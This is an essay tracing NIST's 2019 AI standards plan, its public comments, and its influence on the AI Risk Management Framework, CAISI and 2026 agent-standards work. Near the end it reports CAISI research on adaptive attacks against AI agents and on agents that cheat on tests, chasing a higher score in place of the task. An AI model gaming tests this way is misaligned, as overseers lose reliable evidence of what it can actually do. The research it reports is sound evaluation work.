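The checklist is the most relevant to wrongly specified goals because it would make developers write down what the system is supposed to do before building it. It would also have taken fairly little effort to try.

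The partners also wanted a National Testbed for AI within NIST, which would combine expertise from across the agency's divisions and provide data and computing power to outside researchers. They wanted the plan to signal that standards would become requirements in government contracts, which would give companies a commercial reason to work on safety.

NIST used none of the five ideas in the final plan. It called for AI testbeds in general, as in the draft, but did not propose a safety testbed or a national one. NIST has since set up an institute that tests AI models.

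### What industry wanted

The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2019), a trade association for large technology companies, told NIST in June that leadership in technology comes from industry, while government should take an active part in writing standards and would be a major customer for them. In its *Response to Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), ITI wrote more bluntly that nobody should use standardisation to gain national advantage, a position in tension with the plan's title, *U.S. Leadership in AI*. ITI measured leadership by the ability to build consensus and get good standards adopted, not by the number of committee posts held.

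ITI also disagreed with the safety researchers about procurement. It warned that requiring one specific standard can shut out competitors and raise costs, and that procurement officers often cite standards they don't understand. Both versions of NIST's plan advise flexibility in choosing standards for rules and purchases, which is closer to ITI's position.

IBM (2019) wanted more from the government than ITI did, and asked NIST to convene interested parties and create an "overall AI accountability framework" covering fairness, explainability, robustness and transparency. NIST didn't add this to the plan.

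### From the draft to the final text

The table compares some of the main passages that NIST changed between July and August.

| Subject | Draft, 2 July | Final plan, 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of trustworthy AI, in a text box | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety, privacy | Accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability |
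| What trustworthiness standards cover | Accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, security, reliability | The same six, plus objectivity |
| Points of consensus on ethics | Two | Three |
| Who decides which risks to accept | System owners | System owners and users, "within existing regulations and policies" |
| Benchmarking | "Lead"; no agency suggested | "Spur"; Commerce suggested as lead |
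| Open-source and other new ways to develop standards | "Lead" | "Advance" |
| When to help develop a standard | No appropriate standard exists | No standard exists, or existing ones "do not fully meet agency requirements" |
| Which standards bodies to join | No shortlist and no explanation | No shortlist, with reasons for refusing to make one |

The third point of consensus came from the Oxford group and its partners. NIST had asked commenters to fill in a form with line numbers, reasons and replacement text. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), the form the partners submitted, proposed a new bullet point on keeping AI systems robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles. NIST inserted their sentence unchanged and added "security" to a list of uses for testing, exactly where they had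 proposed.

Two exact matches with one form are strong evidence that NIST worked from it, although another commenter could have suggested the same words. The partners told NIST that the idea behind the new bullet point was one of the OECD's AI principles, which the US government had endorsed, and that other RFI responses had made the same point. They probably supplied the sentence for an idea that NIST already had from several sources.

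They had less success with their other eight requests. They wanted NIST to delete the sentence that left system owners to decide which risks to accept, because it omitted everyone else those decisions affect. They also pointed out that makers of driverless cars already have to follow regulations and standards. NIST kept the sentence but added mentions of users and existing regulations. This addressed the carmaker example but not the objection about third parties.

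The partners also disliked the draft's advice to tie ethical considerations to the degree of risk, since readers might conclude that low-risk systems needed no ethical consideration. NIST kept the advice and only made its wording more precise. The partners also wanted an appendix matching standards bodies and their projects to each area of standards. NIST did not include one, and instead added a passage explaining why it would not single out any body.

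#### Fairness, privacy and robustness

The partners asked NIST to add "fairness and accountability" to the characteristics of trustworthy AI. IBM had also asked for fairness, in its proposed framework and in the documentation of use cases, so the request came from industry as well as from safety researchers. NIST added accountability and objectivity, but did not explain why it chose "objectivity" rather than "fairness". The two overlap but aren't the same. If a bank applied an accurate credit formula identically to every applicant, people could still reasonably argue about whether the results were fair to a poor neighbourhood.

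NIST also didn't explain why it dropped privacy and robustness from its list of trustworthy properties. The draft had two different lists, one in the text box and one in a footnote. The final text box contains all six properties from the footnote, plus objectivity and accountability. NIST may have rebuilt the box from the footnote, which had "resiliency" but neither robustness nor privacy.

In many places, NIST changed the draft's "trustworthy" AI to "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI in the final plan. It also expanded its point about privacy risks.

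#### Microsoft's sentences

Of the commenters discussed here, Microsoft contributed the most wording. In Microsoft's *Comment Template* (2019), the company proposed several passages that NIST used with light editing:

- Many types of organisation develop standards, with varying degrees of formality.
- Existing standards for other technologies, such as data formats and transfer protocols, also apply to AI.
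- Standards for governing information technology apply to AI as well, and new work should take account of them.
- Specialists trained in law and ethics should consider legal, societal and ethical questions.

The wording is distinctive enough to leave little doubt about where it came from. One footnote on privacy combines two international standards that Microsoft suggested with IBM's request that new privacy work fit NIST's Privacy Framework. Microsoft's changes, which were sensible as well as in its own interest, made the plan more cautious about writing new standards and about asking engineers to settle ethical questions.

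Microsoft probably influenced the change from "lead" to "advance" too. It had objected that the government "does not need to lead most OSS [open-source software] projects" and should be able to take part without leading. It raised no such objection to the government's leading role in benchmarking, so its comments don't explain why NIST changed "lead" to "spur" there. In the draft, NIST had asked the government as a whole to lead that work without suggesting a lead agency, which might have meant in practice that no agency led it. The final plan uses a weaker verb but suggests a lead agency.

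Microsoft also asked NIST to name itself the lead for contributing research on risk management to international standards. NIST added the word "standardization" to the text of that action but left research funding agencies as the only suggested lead.

#### Smaller requests

ITI may have persuaded NIST that agencies should help improve standards that only partly meet their needs; at the least, the two agreed. The change is useful because an agency is more likely to find a standard that partly fits than to find none. ITI also wanted a Standards Coordination Board with members from all the relevant agencies and a separate row for interoperability in the table of standards, but NIST kept its single coordinator and its nine areas.

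In another *Comment Template*, Clouse (2019) warned that the column heading "Available" might give the false impression that further work was a low priority. He suggested "Related Standards Available?" instead. NIST kept the heading and explained it in a footnote.

Some matches between the comments and the final plan are only weak evidence that a comment changed it. Ponikvar (2019), in a *Comment Template* from the Department of Homeland Security, pointed out that "agreed upon" needed a hyphen. The final plan has one, but any copy editor would have added it.

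NIST also dropped a research action from the draft. It had asked funders to prioritise work across disciplines that might "identify technical approaches to implement responsible behaviors". The closest equivalent in the final plan is an action on how societal and ethical considerations relate to standards. The dropped wording was vague, but a funder could have used it to justify paying for OpenAI's hazardous virtual worlds or the partners' safety checklist.

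## What became of the plan, and did it lead to NIST's later AI risk work?

A House committee, in a report accompanying the appropriations act for 2021, commended NIST for the plan, encouraged it to carry out the recommendations and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to explain what it had done. President Trump signed the act on 27 December 2020, so the response was due in late June 2021, but NIST dated it 1 March 2022.

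In its report, NIST listed what agencies had done under each of the plan's four recommendations. It rarely said whether an agency had acted because of the plan, so the report is better evidence of what agencies did than of the plan's effect.

### A coordinator, a working group and little participation

The White House science council's AI subcommittee appointed the Standards Coordinator that the plan had called for, choosing Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and one of the plan's four authors. An interagency working group on AI standards followed in April 2021. Its job is to make agencies aware of the standards they need, get more of them involved and coordinate the government's position on drafts. NIST also created a post for an associate director to run its own work on information technology standards, according to NIST's *Plan for Federal AI Standards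 Engagement*.

Tabassi then surveyed the agencies and found that their direct participation in AI standards work was minimal and that some lacked the resources to do more. Nearly all replied that AI mattered to their operations or missions. Agencies also said they couldn't take part seriously without support from senior leaders, and several said their needs were too varied for easy coordination. The agencies did share some needs, including standard contract language for buying AI and ways to check that a product meets a standard.

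The low participation is the report's least flattering finding and probably its most important, because the plan was about participation. NIST didn't report how many staff were involved or how many committees they sat on, so later improvement can't be measured against the survey.

The career path for standards staff, which the plan had recommended and the House committee had directed NIST to develop, was also unfinished. By March 2022 several agencies were still "reviewing options", and NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on an AI occupational series, a federal job category. NIST's *AI Standards*, a web page last updated that April, describes the same review. The new category would help with hiring, but it wouldn't by itself reward engineers for standards work, such as spending a year editing an ISO document.

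### Research, partnerships and allies

NIST had more to report on research. In August 2020 it started a series of workshops, first on trustworthiness in general and then on bias, explainability and measurement. It also produced reports on identifying and managing bias, evaluating users' trust in AI, and the psychology of explanation.

NIST's work on attacks against machine learning shows how the plan's research was supposed to feed into standards. In 2022 NIST was developing a shared vocabulary for these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 report is a later edition of that work. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released another draft, open for comment until 18 December, which focuses on attacks against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST intends the vocabulary to inform other standards.

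The section on public-private partnerships is weaker. Much of it describes research grants, especially the National Science Foundation's AI institutes, whose partners include Amazon, Google and Intel. The foundation launched that programme in October 2019, two months after the plan, probably too soon for the plan to have prompted it. Other entries, such as a General Services Administration tool that helps organisations plan AI investments, have little to do with standards.

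On work with allies, NIST reported a new dialogue with the United Kingdom and US membership of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that had grown to 25 members. It had also helped the State Department draft a plan for working with allies on AI standards. NIST also listed American support for the OECD's AI principles, but the OECD had adopted those before NIST finished the plan. A year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies was due to begin "soon" and would fulfil the plan's advice to track foreign strategies.

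In none of the four parts did NIST name an AI standard that a federal agency had helped to write since 2019.

### Congress orders a framework

The plan's one action on risk management asked only for research to inform standards, with research funders rather than NIST in the lead.

Congress then gave NIST a much larger job through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The Act directed NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, including standards for detecting bias in training data. It also ordered NIST to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, including common definitions of the properties that make a system trustworthy.

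NIST published the result on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
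- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

A hospital using NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework when buying a tumour detector might name a doctor who can suspend its use (govern), note that one clinic has an older scanner (map), test the detector on that clinic's scans (measure) and keep it out of the clinic until the results improve (manage). The 2019 plan would have been little help to the hospital because NIST wrote it for government officials deciding which standards committees to join.

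### Three lists of trustworthy properties

| Property | 2019 plan | 2021 act | AI RMF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security, explainability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, reliability, resilience | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accountability | In a text box only | No | Yes |
| Robustness | No | Yes | Yes, under "valid and reliable" |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency, interpretability | No | Yes | Yes |
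| Fairness and bias | "Objectivity" | Both | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Validation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verification, ethics | No | Yes | Not as separate characteristics |

Congress restored privacy and robustness, which NIST had cut from its 2019 draft, and both are in the AI RMF. Fairness, which IBM and the Oxford group had requested in 2019, replaced "objectivity". By 2023 NIST was wary of the word "objectivity", warning in the framework that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, "whether correct or not".

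Accuracy, reliability, resilience and accountability are on the 2023 list but not in the act, although Congress left room for "other properties". All four are in the 2019 plan, which suggests they came from there, but they could also have come from the order President Trump issued in December 2020, which set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* credits that order, as well as the act, with shaping the framework. The four words are also common in engineering.

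The definitions changed more than the list of properties did. The 2019 plan didn't define its properties, while NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on the subject, takes many of its definitions from international standards bodies. It uses a 2022 ISO/IEC document's definition of robustness, a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This definition settles the earlier confusion between robustness and resilience, and it covers the unfamiliar scanner as well as the deliberate attack. NIST also adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard that was still a working draft when the plan's appendix listed it.

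NIST followed its own advice to use a suitable standard once one exists. It's less clear that the plan contributed to the standard's completion, since so few agencies were taking part.

NIST also dealt with some of the plan's other gaps. It told organisations that the properties can conflict, for example when protecting privacy makes a system less accurate, and said organisations should justify their choices openly. It still declined to set an acceptable level of risk, but it recognised that communities and policymakers can influence that level, and that the people a system harms "are not always direct users". The Oxford group had made a similar point in 2019, without success.

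The problem of wrongly specified goals remains partly unsolved. NIST defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. If a hospital's only requirement for its scheduling software were a shorter average wait, the software could pass validation and still harm patients with complex needs.

### How much did the framework owe to the plan?

NIST says the plan is connected to its later AI risk work. When it began work on the AI RMF in July 2021, it announced that the framework would respond to Congress and be part of its response to the 2019 executive order. Its 2021 request for information in the Federal Register describes the work as "consistent with" the plan. In the finished framework, NIST lists the plan as one of three sources for its broader AI efforts, after the 2020 act and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

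"Consistent with" is a weak claim, since two documents can be consistent without one causing the other. The personal link is stronger. NIST's publication record for *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists only one author by name, Tabassi, who coordinated federal AI standards in the years between the two documents. She would have known the 2019 comments well.

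The similar consultations behind the plan and the AI RMF are weak evidence that one led to the other. For the AI RMF, NIST again asked for information, extended the deadline, held workshops and published drafts, but it publicly named its earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks as its models. Like the AI RMF, those frameworks offer organisations guidance on managing a kind of risk, which the 2019 plan doesn't. The AI RMF's content is closer to the "overall AI accountability framework" that IBM requested in 2019 than to anything in the plan.

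The best evidence for a causal link is a footnote in NIST's 2021 request, where NIST cited the 2020 act and a House committee report as Congress's direction to write the framework. The same report had commended NIST for the plan, so the committee had the plan in mind when it dealt with NIST's work on AI risk. It's therefore plausible that the plan helped persuade legislators that NIST could do the job, but this doesn't show that they would otherwise have chosen another agency or dropped the idea.

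On balance, the act of Congress led to the AI RMF, and the plan helped NIST prepare for it. NIST started work on the framework with experienced staff, a draft vocabulary and a file of public comments. Without the plan, Congress could still have ordered a framework, and NIST would probably have produced something similar, perhaps more slowly.

### A second standards plan

A closer successor to the plan is NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards. President Biden ordered it in October 2023 and, according to NIST, told the agency to follow the principles in the AI RMF. The risk framework was now guiding standards policy, although NIST had written its 2019 standards plan before the framework.

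NIST published a draft in April 2024, received 57 comments and issued the final version, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Tabassi and colleagues, 2024), on 26 July. The new plan keeps the 2019 position that the private sector should lead, and describes the federal government as "just one among many participants". It is broader than the 2019 plan because it covers how American companies, universities and civil society groups, as well as agencies, work with people abroad.

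NIST had promised to report to the President within 180 days on what the government was doing to carry out *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. That period ended on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump rescinded Biden's order. NIST still reissued the plan in April 2025, with minor editorial updates (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025). A White House fact sheet from January 2025 also cites NIST's plan for engagement in AI standards, apparently the 2019 one.

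### New priorities in 2025

Under Biden, NIST set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, shifted its mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness. Much of CAISI's work is still testing. NIST (2026) reported in a March briefing that the centre had agreements giving it access to companies' models before and after release, and that it led a group of agencies assessing risks to national security. CAISI is roughly the kind of facility that OpenAI and the Oxford group requested in 2019, though with more emphasis on security and on competition with China.

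The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. One is to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In March 2026 NIST listed the revised framework among its future work, and in August its online edition of the framework still carried a notice that the revision was in progress.

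The instruction doesn't mention fairness, but NIST may have to rewrite the framework's passage on fairness because it refers to "equality and equity". The 2020 act limits how far the agency can go, because it requires the framework to define fairness, bias and privacy, and neither NIST nor the White House can repeal that requirement. The properties in the 2019 plan were never required by law.

### Standards work in 2026

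NIST is also piloting a new way to develop standards, called "zero drafts." It prepares an early text with public comments, then submits it to a standards body, whose members take over. The first two subjects are how to test AI systems and how to document data sets and models. The approach could help with the problem agencies reported in 2022, because an official can comment on a draft without serving on a committee for years. It also gives NIST more influence over the initial text of a standard than the 2019 plan proposed, although the standards body still decides what to approve. By March, NIST had released outlines but not the full drafts.

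In February, CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: industry-led standards with US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. All three have close counterparts in the 2019 plan. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST also promises gap analyses, which are the third step in the plan's advice to agencies. NIST's tone has become more nationalistic, moving from leadership to "cementing U.S. dominance."

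Interest has grown too. NIST received about 400 submissions when it asked the public about the security of AI agents, compared with 97 for its 2019 request.

Some of CAISI's research bears on NIST's hope, in the plan, that benchmarks would make trustworthiness measurable. The centre built a system that keeps modifying its attacks on an AI agent until one works and records how much effort that takes. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. It has also published research on agents that cheat on standard tests, pursuing a higher score instead of the task. This is a version of the problem of wrongly specified goals, which NIST left out of the plan.

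The newest documents use different language because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice from November, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating what these systems enable people to do, and it calls the centre CAISSI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still say "AI". In 2019 NIST wanted standards to use a uniform vocabulary, but the international committees it works with still write about artificial intelligence, so American officials may now need different terms at home and abroad.
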